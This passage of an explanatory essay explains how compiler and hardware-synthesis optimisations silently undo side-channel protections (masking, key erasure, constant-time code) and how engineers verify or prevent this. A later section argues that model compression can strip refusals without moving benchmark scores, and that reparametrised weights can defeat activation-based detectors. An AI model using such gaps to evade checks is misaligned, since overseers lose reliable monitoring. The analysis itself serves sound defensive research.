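The compiler can also cause a leak without changing the arithmetic, if it reuses a register so that one share overwrites the other. In the simplest example, *Mitigating Power Side Channels during Compilation* (Wang, Sung and Wang, 2019) considers a program that masks a key by computing mask XOR key. For x86, the instruction set of most PCs, the compiler produces one instruction that loads the mask into a register and another that XORs the key into that register. If the mask is 1111 and the key is 0001, the register changes from 1111 to 1110, so the pattern of flipped bits is 0001, which is the key.

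This holds for every mask, because

mask XOR (mask XOR key) = key.

Each of the two values is random on its own, but the change from one to the other is not. The average power consumption at that instant therefore depends on the number of 1s in the key.

The x86 instruction set makes this hard to avoid because its XOR instruction writes the result over one of the two inputs. If it overwrites the mask, the change in the register's value reveals the key. If it overwrites the key, the register held the unmasked key beforehand. Special hardware can get around this by supplying the shares ready-made, so that the processor never handles the unmasked key. Wang and colleagues point out that a leak can still occur later if the compiler puts the two shares in the same register one after the other.

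Using more shares does not necessarily help. Wang and colleagues compiled a second-order multiplication, which splits the key into three shares so that two probes should not reveal it. One register first held the XOR of two masks and then the XOR of those masks and the key. The difference is again the key, so a single transition reveals it. They found similar leaks in LLVM's output for x86, ARM and MIPS processors. Their evidence comes from analysing the compiled code with a standard model that estimates power consumption by counting flipped bits, and they rely on earlier work for the link between this model and real devices.

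### An erasure that disappears

Compilers also remove protections other than masking. Cryptographic software usually overwrites a key with zeros after using it, in case an attacker later reads the memory. The program never reads these zeros, so the compiler treats the write as a dead store, meaning a write that nothing reads, and deletes it to save time. D'Silva, Payer and Song use this as their main example in *The Correctness-Security Gap in Compiler Optimization* because several groups have formally proved that dead-store elimination is correct. GCC eliminates dead stores by default whenever optimisation is on. The program's outputs are the same with or without the erasure, but without it the key remains in memory.

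D'Silva and colleagues also discuss two optimisations that keep the erasure but change where or when a secret exists. Inlining copies the body of a function into the code that calls it and merges their areas of working memory, so a password that should have existed only briefly may stay in memory as long as the calling function runs. Code motion may load a secret before a check on the program's privileges instead of after it, if the compiler predicts that the check will usually succeed.

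Programmers have tried to disguise the erasure. Simon, Chisnall and Anderson describe in *What you get is what you C* how the OpenSSL library wrote a changing pattern instead of zeros and then read part of it back, so that the write looked useful. Another trick is to put the erasing function in a separate file, so that the compiler cannot see what it does while compiling the caller. Link-time optimisation, which analyses the files together, can defeat this. The 2011 C standard includes an erasing function that compilers must not remove, but Simon and colleagues note that few compilers supported it.

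### Turning arithmetic back into branches

A second, related protection is constant-time code, in which neither the branches nor the memory addresses depend on a secret. If a program takes one branch when a key bit is 1 and another when it is 0, its running time may reveal the bit, sometimes over a network. The memory addresses it reads can also reveal a secret, because recently used data sits in a fast cache and another program on the same machine can measure this.

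To choose between x and y according to a secret bit b, a careful programmer therefore avoids "if" and computes s = 0 − b. In a computer's binary arithmetic, s consists entirely of 1s if b is 1, and entirely of 0s if b is 0. The expression

(x AND s) OR (y AND NOT s)

then equals x in the first case and y in the second, and the processor executes the same instructions either way. A compiler that matches this pattern may replace it with the branch that the programmer was trying to avoid.

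Simon and colleagues tested four ways of writing such a selection, using three versions of Clang to compile for an old 32-bit x86 processor. They compiled each one both as a library function and inlined into its caller, giving eight cases. At the common optimisation level O2, Clang 3.0 inserted a jump in three of the eight cases, and Clang 3.3 and 3.9 did so in six. Only one of the four ways stayed free of jumps throughout. It did the same calculation as one of those that failed but split it among several small functions, and a programmer could not have predicted from the C standard that this would make a difference.

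Those were small test functions, but Schneider, Lain and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Bad*, looked for the problem in eight widely used cryptographic libraries. They compiled the libraries with more than twenty versions of GCC and LLVM, for six types of processor and at up to seven optimisation levels. They planned 44,604 experiments, each on one algorithm in one compiled program. They ran each program in an emulator with different keys while keeping all other inputs and random numbers fixed, so any difference in the branches taken or the addresses read had to come from the key. They also tried to filter out leaks already in the source code.

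Of the 5,716 programs that compiled successfully, 469 (8.2%) had at least one branch that depended on a secret, and 378 (6.6%) had at least one memory access that did. These problems affected five of the eight libraries, including HACL*, whose source code had been formally proven free of such leaks. LLVM versions 13 to 15 added a secret-dependent branch to HACL*'s elliptic-curve code for RISC-V and 32-bit x86 processors at every optimisation level except O0, which disables most optimisation.

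Schneider and colleagues found more affected programs for the less common processors than for 64-bit x86 and ARM, perhaps because library developers do less checking for those processors. They didn't test whether an attacker could exploit each leak, and some may reveal very little. But comparing eight runs can miss leaks that appear only for unusual keys.

Disabling optimisation does not always solve the problem either, because some code needs optimisation to be safe. BoringSSL, Google's version of OpenSSL, contains generic code with an "if" that its developers expected the compiler to turn into arithmetic. With optimisation disabled (O0), the compiler left the branch in place.

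### Which passes are responsible

*Fun with flags* (Geimer and Maurice, 2025) traced such leaks to individual compiler passes. It compared an older and a newer version of both GCC and LLVM, and found two leaks in the BearSSL library that were present with LLVM 18 but not with LLVM 12. Both are in code that looks up one entry in a table. To hide which entry it needs, the code reads all of them and uses the arithmetic trick above to keep only the right one. An outer loop goes through the entries, and an inner loop copies the words of each entry.

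In the code for RSA, a public-key encryption and signature method, the leak arises as follows.

1. A pass called InstCombine simplifies arithmetic. It replaces the trick with LLVM's internal "select" instruction, which picks one of two values. This is still safe if the compiler later turns it into a conditional move, a processor instruction that makes the choice without a branch.
2. Within the inner loop, the condition is always the same. A pass called loop unswitching therefore tests it once, before the loop, and makes two copies of the loop, one for each answer. The copy for unwanted entries does nothing, so later passes delete it. What remains is a branch that skips the copying for every entry except the secret one.
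3. If one disables loop unswitching, vectorisation causes the leak instead. It processes four words at once, and since x86 has no conditional move for groups of words, the compiler uses a branch.
4. If one disables vectorisation as well, a pass that converts conditional moves into jumps still introduces a branch, because a jump can sometimes save a memory access.

The RSA code became constant-time only when all three later passes were disabled, so a developer who disabled just one would still have a leak. Passes can also cancel each other's effects. In BearSSL's code for elliptic-curve signatures, one combination of passes turned the select back into the original arithmetic, which accidentally restored the protection.

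GCC added fewer leaks in these tests. They occurred where the source used C's conditional operator, which GCC first represents as a branch. GCC normally removes this branch later, but other passes, such as loop unswitching, can rearrange the code in a way that prevents the removal. Geimer and Maurice confirm that newer versions of LLVM leak more often, though they found few new leaks in their tests.

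In *Do Compilers Break Constant-time Guarantees?*, Gerlach, Pietsch and Schwarz found violations in 93 of 127 algorithms and in 1,845 of 12,917 test cases. These totals don't isolate the effect of compilers, because they include algorithms whose source code was never constant-time, such as ciphers that use a secret value to look up a table entry. Their tests on small building blocks are more informative. Of the samples that looked constant-time in C, 33% compiled to a leaking program, while 56% of the samples that leaked in C compiled to a safe one. The optimisations were not intended to cause or repair leaks.

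Gerlach and colleagues found support for BearSSL's claim to be constant-time when they tested its symmetric ciphers and hash functions on x86. The other two studies found leaks in RSA and elliptic-curve code. These results need not conflict, because one part of a library can be safe while another is not, and a result for one processor cannot be assumed to hold for another.

### The dispute over the language standard

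When a programmer complained to GCC's developers about a deleted erasure, one replied that GCC 3.2 tried to preserve only the meaning that the C standard gives to a program. By that measure, deleting the erasure was not a bug. D'Silva and colleagues cite this reply as typical of a long debate on the mailing lists of GCC and the Linux kernel. Compiler developers also argue that a compiler cannot distinguish an erasure that matters from the many useless writes in ordinary programs, and that preserving every step of the source would be very slow. D'Silva and colleagues mention a factor of five.

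Compiler developers suggest inline assembly for the few programmers who need exact control. It lets them put processor instructions directly into C code. Geimer and Maurice quote the reply LLVM's developers gave to a request for constant-time support: "there is already a pretty reasonable approach: inline assembly". Javaid and colleagues did something similar when they replaced their masked function with assembly.

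Security engineers reply that inline assembly makes them rewrite and recheck the critical code for every type of processor, which C was meant to avoid. It may not stay reliable either, as Geimer and Maurice mention a Sun compiler that optimised inline assembly too. The keyword "volatile", which tells the compiler to carry out every access to a variable, has similar problems. According to Simon and colleagues, LLVM developers once concluded that the compiler could remove even a volatile write if the memory belonged to the current function and nothing could ever read the result.

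Simon and colleagues mainly complain that C gives programmers no way to state what they need. Programmers therefore hide their intentions from the compiler, and a later version detects them. Simon and colleagues point out that compilers already guarantee behaviour that the standard doesn't when enough users want it. For example, the standard leaves the result undefined when a signed number grows too large for its type, but GCC has an option that makes the number wrap around to negative values, and the Linux kernel uses it. This precedent weakens the argument that a compiler can only follow the standard, but it doesn't settle who should do the work. So far, compiler developers have succeeded in leaving it to programmers. Many LLVM developers liked the idea of a built-in constant-time selection, but nobody maintained the code, and similar requests to GCC were unsuccessful.

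How much such a guarantee slows a program depends on how much code it covers. *FreeSBee* (2026), which presents a compiler pass that enforces constant-time execution, describes compilers that would recognise annotations on secret data and limit their optimisations only where the programmer has marked. The rest of the program could run as fast as before.

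## Why does a proof of equal outputs say nothing about leakage?

The formal proofs that dead-store elimination is correct contain no mistake, even though this optimisation can leave a secret key in memory. They establish functional equivalence, which means that the optimised program gives the same outputs as the original. They do not cover erasing a key or masking a secret, because these are not properties of the outputs.

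### Two definitions

Let f be the function that the original design computes and g the function that the optimised design computes. The two designs are functionally equivalent if

f(x) = g(x) for every permitted input x.

In a masked design, x and f(x) stand for the real values, not their shares. Ishai and colleagues therefore put an encoder before the masked circuit to split the inputs into shares, and a decoder after it to recombine the outputs. They assume that nobody can probe the encoder or decoder, and require all three together to behave like the original circuit.

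For masking, let W be a set of at most d wires in one design, and let P(W = w | s) be the probability, over all the random bits, that these wires carry the values w when the secret is s. The design is masked at order d if

P(W = w | s) = P(W = w | s′)

for every such set W, all values w and every pair of secrets s and s′. Equivalence compares two designs and involves only their inputs and outputs. Masking concerns a single design and involves all of its wires. A circuit with 1,000 wires has 499,500 pairs of wires, and second-order masking sets a requirement for each pair.

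No test of outputs can decide whether a design meets the masking definition. Take the second output share of the masked AND gate, grouped in two ways:

((r XOR A0B1) XOR A1B0) XOR A1B1

(r XOR (A0B1 XOR A1B0)) XOR A1B1.

The two versions give the same output for all 32 possible values of the five input bits, but only the upper version is secure at first order. A test that uses only inputs and outputs has identical data for both versions, so it must give the same result for both and be wrong about one of them. Running more tests does not solve this, and neither does proving that the outputs match for every input.

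### What a correctness proof observes

D'Silva and colleagues use the term "correctness-security gap" for cases where an optimisation preserves what a program computes but violates a security guarantee of the source code. They explain the gap by the choice of observations. In their framework, an optimisation is correct if an observer cannot distinguish the original program from the optimised one, so the definition is incomplete until someone specifies what the observer sees.

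They illustrate this with two small programs. One sets x = 5 and y = x + 1, and the other sets x = 3 and y = x + 3. Both end with y = 6, so an observer who sees only the final y cannot tell them apart. Seeing x as well reveals the difference, but seeing only whether each variable is odd or even does not, because 5 and 3 are both odd.

Proofs about compilers usually leave this choice implicit and adopt the idealised machine of the language standard. On that machine, a function's local variables stop existing when the function returns, so a key cannot remain in memory. D'Silva and colleagues also point out that some proofs treat evaluating a whole expression as one step. If one statement in masked code computes a chain of XORs, such a proof has no intermediate values, so it treats the two groupings above as the same.

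D'Silva and colleagues propose more realistic machine models, which would make leakage part of what the observer sees. But a proof that required the same observations before and after optimisation would rule out most optimisations, since even deleting a useless instruction changes the running time. It is more practical to let the optimised program leak something different from the original and require only that what it leaks does not depend on the secret, a property that cannot be checked from one run.

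### Properties of many runs

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives a general theory of this kind of requirement. It describes a run by its trace, the sequence of states the system passes through. A trace property is a condition that each run meets or violates by itself. For example, "the program never writes to the network after reading a file" is a trace property, because one bad run is enough to show that the program violates it.

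A hyperproperty is a condition on the whole set of runs. For example, a system may be required to keep its mean response time over all runs below one second, and a single slow run does not violate that requirement. An example closer to masking is the requirement that a system that splits a secret into k shares must not output all k of them across its runs. Each run may output only one share and look harmless, but together the runs reveal the secret. Masking is also a hyperproperty. A single run in which some wire carries a 1 does not show a leak, because there is a leak only if 1s are more frequent for one secret than for another.

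The distinction between trace properties and hyperproperties matters for refinement, the usual way of proving that an implementation meets its specification. A new system refines an old one if the old one was allowed to do everything the new one can do. Refinement always preserves trace properties, because if every permitted run is good, so is every run that remains. It may not preserve hyperproperties. In Clarkson and Schneider's example, a system can freely choose to output 0, 1 or a secret bit h. Both 0 and 1 are possible whatever h is, so the set of possible outputs reveals nothing about h. A system that always outputs h is a valid refinement, because h was a permitted choice, but it reveals the secret every time.

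Masking can fail in the same way. If a specification required only that the bit r be 0 or 1, an implementation that always used 0 would refine it and still compute every output correctly, but r would no longer hide anything.

Clarkson and Schneider show that refinement does preserve hyperproperties that are closed under subsets, meaning that if a set of runs satisfies the property, so does any smaller set taken from it. One example is the requirement that any two runs with the same public inputs look the same to the observer, because removing runs cannot create a pair that violates it. Constant-time code has to satisfy a condition of exactly this form. Refinement would therefore preserve that condition if the traces in the proof included the leakage, but in an ordinary compiler proof they do not. Barthe (2026), in *Formalization of Security*, a survey of machine-checked proofs, accordingly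 states that the notion of refinement used for compiler correctness does not preserve security properties.

Choices that the source language leaves open cause further trouble. C, for example, does not fix where in memory a function's temporary variables go. Conoly, Erbsen and Chlipala (2025), in *Smooth, Integrated Proofs of Cryptographic Constant Time for Nondeterministic Programs and Compilers*, point out that an ordinary correctness theorem would let a compiler make such choices by looking at secret data. They state the missing requirement with a function. Suppose a program reads a username u, which may leak, and a passphrase s, which may not, and let k be everything that leaks during a run. Then there must be one function f such that

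k = f(u) for every u and every s.

The same f must work for all passphrases. If f could differ between passphrases, the constant function that returns s would satisfy the equation even for a program that leaks s.

### What a proof of preservation needs

In *Secure compilation of side-channel countermeasures*, Barthe, Grégoire and Laporte developed a method for proving that a compiler pass preserves the constant-time property. They label each step of a program with the information it leaks, which is the direction of any branch and the address of any memory access. A program is constant-time if any two runs with the same public inputs leak the same sequence of information. A pass preserves this property if it turns every constant-time program into a constant-time program.

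Barthe and colleagues note that most optimisations change what a program leaks, which rules out the obvious strategy of proving that the compiled program leaks exactly what the source program leaks. For instance, when a program has more variables than the processor has registers, the compiler keeps some variables in memory, and each access to one adds an address to the leakage.

Their alternative is the constant-time simulation. An ordinary correctness proof compares one run of the source program with one run of the compiled program and shows that the two stay in corresponding states. A constant-time simulation compares four runs: two of the source program, with the same public inputs but different secrets, and the two matching runs of the compiled program. At each step, we assume that the two source runs leak the same thing, and must prove that the two compiled runs also leak the same thing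 as each other and end in states from which the argument can continue. By induction, the complete leakages of the two compiled runs are equal.

The proof is short for variables moved to memory. The compiled program leaks their new addresses, which the source program did not, but these addresses lie at fixed distances from the top of the program's working memory. They are therefore the same in both compiled runs and reveal nothing. The method also reuses an existing correctness proof.

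*Non-interference Preserving Optimising Compilation* (Rosemann, Hack and Garg, 2025) uses a small program to show that dead-code elimination is harder. The program has a secret bit a and a public variable X, and the observer sees every value written to X. If a is true, the program writes 1 to X, writes 2 to X, then copies X into a. If a is false, it writes 1 to X, copies X into a, then writes 2 to X. Nothing reads X afterwards. In each branch, one of the two values written to X is never read, so the compiler deletes that write.

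| Secret bit a | Writes to X before | Useless write | Writes to X after |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | 1, 2 | 1 | 2 |
| false | 1, 2 | 2 | 1 |

Before the optimisation the observer sees the same sequence in both cases. Afterwards, the single remaining value reveals a.

Rosemann and colleagues then replace `a` in the branch condition with a public variable. The compiler deletes the same two writes, but the program now stays secure because two runs with the same public inputs always take the same branch. One established way to prove this, used for the cryptographic compiler Jasmin, is to find a single function that maps each leaked event in the source program to what the compiled program leaks in its place. If two runs leak the same events in the source program, they must then also leak the same events in the compiled program. No such function exists here, because it would have to map "1 written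 to X" to nothing in one branch and to itself in the other. The technique therefore rejects this optimisation even though it is harmless. Correctness proofs have the opposite problem, since they can accept an optimisation that introduces a leak.

They solve this by attaching a separate map to each place in the program, in this case "delete" or "keep". If the branch is public, both runs pass through the same places and use the same maps. If the branch is secret, one has to compare the maps on its two sides. Here they are "delete, keep" and "keep, delete", and the mismatch shows that there is a leak. The result also depends on what the observer can see. If the observer could see only that the program wrote to X, and not the value, both sides would show one write after the optimisation, and even the secret branch would be safe.

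Barthe reports machine-checked proofs that the Jasmin compiler and a slightly modified version of CompCert, a formally verified C compiler, preserve constant-time code. He finds it perhaps surprising that existing verified compilers mostly did so already. But each proof covers only the leakage in its model. *Preservation of Speculative Constant-Time by Compilation* (Arranz Olmos, Barthe and colleagues, 2025) examines a stricter property, which also covers instructions that a processor executes provisionally after guessing the outcome of a branch. It shows that some secure programs lost this property when compiled with Jasmin. These proofs do not cover masking either. In the model of Conoly and colleagues, an addition leaks only the fact that it took place, not the numbers involved, so a compiler could satisfy their theorem and still add two shares together.

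### Three conditions for a silent loss

*Reconciling Optimization with Secure Compilation* (Vu, Cohen and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of a protection disappearing unnoticed. A function compares two strings in a loop and counts its progress with a variable i. To defend against fault attacks, the programmer keeps a second counter, i2, and checks after the loop that i2 has reached the end. Without a fault, i and i2 are always equal, so the compiler removes the second counter and the check.

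Three conditions hold in this example, as they do when a tool removes masking:

1. The tool's contract does not include the property. The compiler promises to preserve inputs and outputs, and resistance to disturbance is neither.
2. The protection looks redundant under that contract. This can apply to a component, such as the second counter, but also to an order of operations or to the separation of two pieces of logic.
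3. The acceptance tests check only the contract. Every test of the string comparison still passes.

It helps to change the compiler's contract, what the compiler treats as redundant, or what is tested. A compiler proven to preserve constant-time execution has that property in its contract. Marking a variable as volatile is meant to stop the compiler from treating accesses to it as redundant. Measuring a chip's power consumption tests something the contract leaves out.

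### Where the gap could arise in a language model

The argument about the two groupings of an XOR does not apply to refusals, because a refusal is an output. If, on every prompt, a build gave every possible reply the same probability as the original does, its refusal rate would be the same on any set of prompts. The same holds for a harmful behaviour that only a rare phrase triggers, because that behaviour is also an output, even though it may be very hard to find.

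A weaker guarantee would also be enough, for example that on every prompt the probability of any given set of replies differs by at most one percentage point between the build and the original. Refusals are one such set, so the refusal rate could change by at most one point. Compression methods offer no such guarantee, and testing cannot provide one, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^47 different ten-token prompts. Developers instead measure an average over a test set, which can barely change even when behaviour on a few prompts changes completely.

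Suppose 10 of 1,000 test prompts call for a refusal. The original model handles 900 prompts well, including those 10, and scores 90%. A compressed version that has lost every refusal but is otherwise identical scores 89%. The standard error of a 90% score on 1,000 prompts is about 0.95 points, so a developer could easily mistake the drop for noise. If the compressed version also gets ten answers right that the original got wrong, the score doesn't change at all. Losing every refusal also has no effect on the score if the test contains only mathematics questions. But on 100 prompts that all call for refusal, the same loss would take the score from 100% to 0%.

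Two of the three conditions carry over easily to model compression. A developer who requires only that the loss on a quality metric be small has left refusals out of the contract, and may leave them out of the tests as well. Redundancy carries over less well, because plain rounding treats all weights alike, whether or not they are superfluous. But some pruning methods score each part of a model by its contribution on sample text. If the sample contains no harmful requests, parts that matter only for refusing them may appear useless.

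### Properties that outputs cannot settle

Some properties of a model do resemble masking, because they concern the values inside it. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, study networks with two layers of weights, W1 and W2, which compute

y = W2 W1 x.

The product W1x is the hidden representation, the values that the first layer passes to the second. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W1 with QW1 and W2 with W2Q⁻¹ changes the hidden representation to QW1x but leaves y the same for every x, because Q and its inverse cancel. Braun and colleagues use this freedom to arrange a network's hidden representations in the shape of an elephant while the network still solves its task perfectly.

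With single numbers in place of matrices, let W1 = 2 and W2 = 3, so that y = 6x. Choosing Q = 10 changes the weights to 20 and 0.3, and y is still 6x. Suppose a detector raises an alarm when the hidden value exceeds 10. It responds to inputs above 5 in the original network, but to inputs above 0.5 in the altered one. Comparing the two networks' outputs would not show that the detector had stopped working as intended. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) makes a similar distinction for language models: the function from inputs to outputs is enough to describe what a model does, but interpreting the model requires understanding the computation behind it.

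Two networks with equal outputs can also react differently to changes in their weights. If the last weight in the example grows by 0.05, the output for x = 1 rises from 6 to 6.1 in the original network but from 6 to 7 in the altered one. Quantisation usually adapts its spacing to the size of the weights, which would remove the difference in this simple case. Braun and colleagues proved that, in two-layer linear networks, good performance on new data or noisy inputs does not determine the hidden representations, whereas robustness to noise in the weights restricts them considerably. They found the same pattern in simulations of nonlinear networks but did not test language models.

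## How do engineers catch or prevent the loss?

Since an equivalence check doesn't detect leakage, engineers need other safeguards for masking. They can stop the tool from making changes that break the masking, verify the netlist it produces, use a tool built for masked circuits, or measure the finished device. Each method involves tradeoffs and misses leaks that another can find.

### Restricting the optimiser

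The broadest safeguard is to switch off optimisations for the whole design. Gigerl and colleagues report that designers usually do this with the keep-hierarchy option, which also blocks harmless optimisations in parts that handle no secrets. In Balihar and Novotný's AES design, it increased the number of lookup tables by about a fifth.

Vivado has narrower settings, such as separate options to disable table combining and retiming, and a "dont_touch" attribute that protects individual wires. But disabling one optimisation leaves the others on, and an engineer who wants to protect only the critical wires has to know which ones they are. That is hard to tell in a large design without a verifier.

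Programmers often use volatile variables for the same purpose, but this also fixes the order of the accesses, even where the protection doesn't depend on that order. Vu and colleagues consider that this adds too much overhead for fine-grained protections, such as a defence against fault attacks that increments a counter after every statement.

Their alternative is the opaque observation. It is a function that returns its argument unchanged, but the compiler has to treat the result as an unknown value. To add a new mask n to a key k before removing the old mask m, a program computes

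1. t = (k XOR m) XOR n
2. t = opaque(t)
3. result = t XOR m.

After the second line, the compiler cannot determine how t relates to k, m and n, so it cannot regroup the XORs across that line. To preserve an erasure, the program passes the erased memory to a similar function and sends the result to a dummy output, so that the zeros appear to be used.

These functions produce no machine instructions, because LLVM removes them when it writes the final code. The overhead comes mainly from optimisations that the compiler can no longer perform, so it depends on how many values the programmer protects. Vu and colleagues needed almost no changes to LLVM's individual passes, and the programmer doesn't have to know which pass is dangerous.

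Opaque observations do not stop the compiler from adding branches. For example, if a program multiplies x by a secret bit b, the compiler can infer that the product is either 0 or x and replace the multiplication with a branch on b. Vu and colleagues repaired this case by calculating the factor from an opaque value, but they know of no real solution to the general problem. An observation also does not determine which register later holds a value, so one share could still overwrite another.

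Geimer and Maurice prevent timing leaks by disabling the compiler passes that cause them, using compiler flags, some of which are undocumented. In their tests, disabling a small number of passes removed every leak that the compilers had added to constant-time source code, and the programs lost little speed. Developers can do this without changing their code or their compiler.

The tests covered only 64-bit x86 programs and compared runs with 16 random secret inputs, so leaks on other processors or with rarer inputs could remain. A later compiler version may also add a new pass that causes leaks. The result does not carry over to masking, because the detector compares branches and memory addresses, and regrouping an XOR changes neither.

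### Verifying the final netlist

A verifier has to check whether any wire depends on a secret. Trying every input works for a single gate, but a circuit with 40 input bits has about a trillion combinations. REBECCA and FENIX (a tool that Gigerl and colleagues built for FPGA netlists) instead track which inputs each wire correlates with.

Both tools write the bit 0 as 1 and the bit 1 as −1. XOR then becomes multiplication, and AND becomes a polynomial:

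x AND y = ½ + ½x + ½y − ½xy.

Each term with a non-zero coefficient stands for a correlation. The term xy, for example, means the output correlates with x XOR y. These terms make up the wire's correlation set.

Gigerl and colleagues use the small circuit (p XOR q) AND r as an example. The XOR gate outputs pq, so its correlation set contains only that term. Substituting pq for x and r for y in the formula for AND gives

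½ + ½pq + ½r − ½pqr,

so the set for the final output contains a constant, pq, r and pqr. If p and q are the two shares of a secret and r is a random bit, then the term pq is the secret itself with no random bit to cover it, and the verifier reports a leak. If q is a fresh random bit instead, and p and r are shares of two different secrets, every term is harmless. The share p appears only together with q, and r alone is a single share.

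To save time, the tools keep the list of terms and discard the coefficients. They can then derive each gate's list from the lists of its inputs, but the result may include terms that cancel out. For example, (a AND b) XOR (a AND NOT b) always equals a, but the derived list also includes b. These extra terms can cause false alarms but cannot hide a leak, because every term with a non-zero coefficient stays on the list.

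To account for glitches, FENIX ignores the function stored in a lookup table and lists every product of the table's inputs. A table with inputs A0, B1 and r has eight such products, and none contains both shares of a secret. The merged five-input table in the leaking Vivado design has 32 such products, including A0A1, which stands for the secret A.

The engineer labels each input of the circuit as a share, a random bit or unimportant. FENIX then turns the correlation sets into a logical formula, and a general-purpose solver searches it for a leak. If the solver finds one, FENIX reports the gate and clock cycle, so the engineer can switch off combining for that table alone. FENIX found the leak in the merged gate in under 0.1 seconds. Larger circuits take much longer, as the laptop times for domain-oriented designs show.

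| Masked design | Nodes in the netlist | Without glitches | With glitches |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order AND, 8 bits | 107 | 0.1 s | 0.1 s |
| Second-order AND, 8 bits | 219 | 2.1 s | 19 s |
| Third-order AND, 8 bits | 371 | 1.3 min | 1.9 h |
| First-order round of the cipher Ascon | 5,136 | 9 min | 9.5 h |
| First-order AES S-box | 409 | 4.5 min | no result after a week |

The S-box has less than a tenth as many nodes as the Ascon round, so size alone doesn't explain the last row. FENIX built the formula for the S-box in three seconds, but the solver then ran for a week without an answer, and the S-box is the part of AES where designers most need one. Gigerl and colleagues blame the S-box's complicated structure and their choice of solver. They add that REBECCA's developers checked one secret bit at a time, which makes the problem much easier. The third-order AND gate takes 0.1 seconds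 when one bit is checked instead of eight.

### False alarms from shared hardware

FENIX cannot verify circuits with control signals or state machines, which rules out many designs from high-level synthesis. To save area, high-level synthesis often reuses one component for several operations. For example, a masked AND gate needs four products, and a circuit with two multipliers can compute two of them per clock cycle. A controller sets multiplexers to select the right inputs in each cycle.

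REBECCA can analyse such circuits but doesn't account for what the controller does. In an example from Sarma and colleagues (2026), one multiplier receives only A0 with B0 or A1 with B1. REBECCA also checks A0 with B1, a cross product that would need fresh randomness, and reports a leak that cannot occur in normal operation. It rejected six designs that Sarma and colleagues consider secure, including two masked S-boxes of the cipher PRESENT.

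The tool MaskedHLSVerif builds a separate circuit for each state of the controller, containing only the operations active in that state and the earlier operations they depend on. REBECCA then checks each circuit separately. All six designs passed, and t-tests on up to ten million simulated traces found no leakage either.

This check assumes that the control signals are stable. If a select signal glitches, a multiplier may briefly receive a combination that the controller never chooses, and the separate circuits leave out this switching. Sarma and colleagues themselves warned in *MaskedHLS* that a controller may introduce glitches. The simulated traces offer some reassurance because they came from the complete designs, but a simulation reproduces glitches only as well as it models the circuit's delays.

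### Synthesis tools for masked circuits

Engineers can also make masking a requirement of the tool from the start. MaskedHLS, the high-level synthesis tool in the paper of that name, translates each operation in the C code directly into hardware, without regrouping operations. The programmer marks where the masking scheme needs registers. Because each register delays a signal by one clock cycle, the tool must also add registers on parallel paths to keep values from different cycles from meeting at the same gate.

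To find the positions, MaskedHLS uses retiming, the same technique that broke the second-order AND gate. If w(u, v) is the number of registers on the wire from component u to component v, retiming changes it to

w(u, v) + r(v) − r(u),

where r(v) is the number of registers that the tool moves from the outputs of v to its inputs. Along a path, every r except the first and last cancels. All paths from the circuit's inputs to its outputs therefore gain the same number of registers, and the signals stay aligned. Extra constraints keep the registers that masking needs in place.

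For a PRESENT S-box with domain-oriented masking, this took 52 registers and 3 clock cycles, compared with 168 registers and 5 cycles when Sarma and colleagues inserted registers by hand without optimising their number. Over eight designs, the average reduction was 73.9% in registers and 45.7% in latency.

The registers still take up a lot of space. The PRESENT S-boxes were on average 2.97 times as large as versions without registers, which have no protection against glitches. The AES average was 6.85 times, mostly because one of the four designs was about 20 times as large. The other three were 1.8 to 3.1 times as large.

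MaskedHLS controls only its own step. An ordinary synthesis tool still has to turn MaskedHLS's output into gates, so Sarma and colleagues used don't-touch commands to keep that tool from undoing the masking.

S. V., Gierlichs and Verbauwhede (2026), in *A Graph-Theoretic Framework for Randomness Optimization in First-Order Masked Circuits*, describe an optimisation that saves random bits without giving up first-order security. It starts from the output shares of the domain-oriented AND gate, which simplify to

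C0 = (A0 AND B) XOR r and C1 = (A1 AND B) XOR r,

because B0 XOR B1 equals B. The random bits that masked B cancel at this point and do not pass through the gate, so another part of the circuit may be able to use them again.

Reusing a random bit is safe at first order if no single probe can observe both uses. For each glitch-extended probe, the method lists the random bits it might observe and requires all bits on that list to be different. This is a graph-colouring problem in which each gate's random bit is a point and a line joins any two bits on the same list. The aim is to use as few colours as possible while giving joined points different colours. Each colour then stands for one physical random bit. Every probe still observes distinct, independent random bits, so the distribution of its observations is unchanged.

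In a 32-bit Kogge–Stone adder, a fast design that calculates many carries in parallel, the number of random inputs fell from 259 to 27. The registers that deliver the random bits in the right cycle add about 5–11% to the area of the adders tested. The number of random bits needed for an AES S-box fell only from 68 to 52, because the S-box mixes its values so thoroughly that about 91% of pairs conflict.

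S. V. and colleagues then retested every optimised design with PROLEAD, a program that simulates a circuit and checks whether the values observable with glitch-extended probes depend on the secret. It detected no leakage in 100 million simulated traces. They used simulation because exhaustive verification was infeasible for circuits as large as the adders. The guarantee covers only one probe, since an observer with two could see both uses of a bit.

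*PoSyn* reduces leakage without masking. For each sensitive part of a circuit, it searches for the combination of standard gates with the lowest score on a formula that includes the gates' capacitance and driving strength (roughly, how much current they can supply). In simulated attacks on one AES design, the share of attempts that recovered the key fell from 65% to 5%. The slowest path became 4–22% slower, depending on the design and the gate library.

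The evidence for PoSyn is weak. Each experiment used only 4,000 traces, whereas Gigerl and colleagues recorded millions to find the leaks in their gates. When explaining its cost formula, PoSyn recommends weaker gates for sensitive variables, but the formula divides by driving strength and so penalises weak gates. The security proof assumes that leakage depends on the cost, and does not show that the lowest available cost means no leakage.

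### Measuring the device

Some leaks come from physical effects that a netlist doesn't describe. Suppose a chip sends two shares, s0 and s1, along neighbouring wires that both start at 0. The wires act as a small capacitor, which charges only if they end up at different voltages, so the extra power depends on s0 XOR s1, which is the secret. In the netlist, the two wires share no gate, so a verifier that considers only gates and glitches would accept the design. The robust probing model of Faust and colleagues can represent this coupling, but engineers need to know which wires are side by side to apply it.

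A t-test on the real chip captures coupling and everything else that affects the power, but it can miss a weak leak with too few traces. In the simulations for *MaskedHLS*, an unmasked PRESENT S-box exceeded the t-test threshold of 4.5 after about 6,000 traces. The version with domain-oriented masking exceeded it after about 220,000, so a test with 100,000 traces would have passed the masked version.

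An attacker needs more traces to exploit a weaker leak, and Sarma and colleagues treat a higher number of traces as a sign of better security. But in theory, a first-order masked circuit has no difference in average power to detect, however many traces one collects, so the crossing at 220,000 traces is a reason to look for a flaw.

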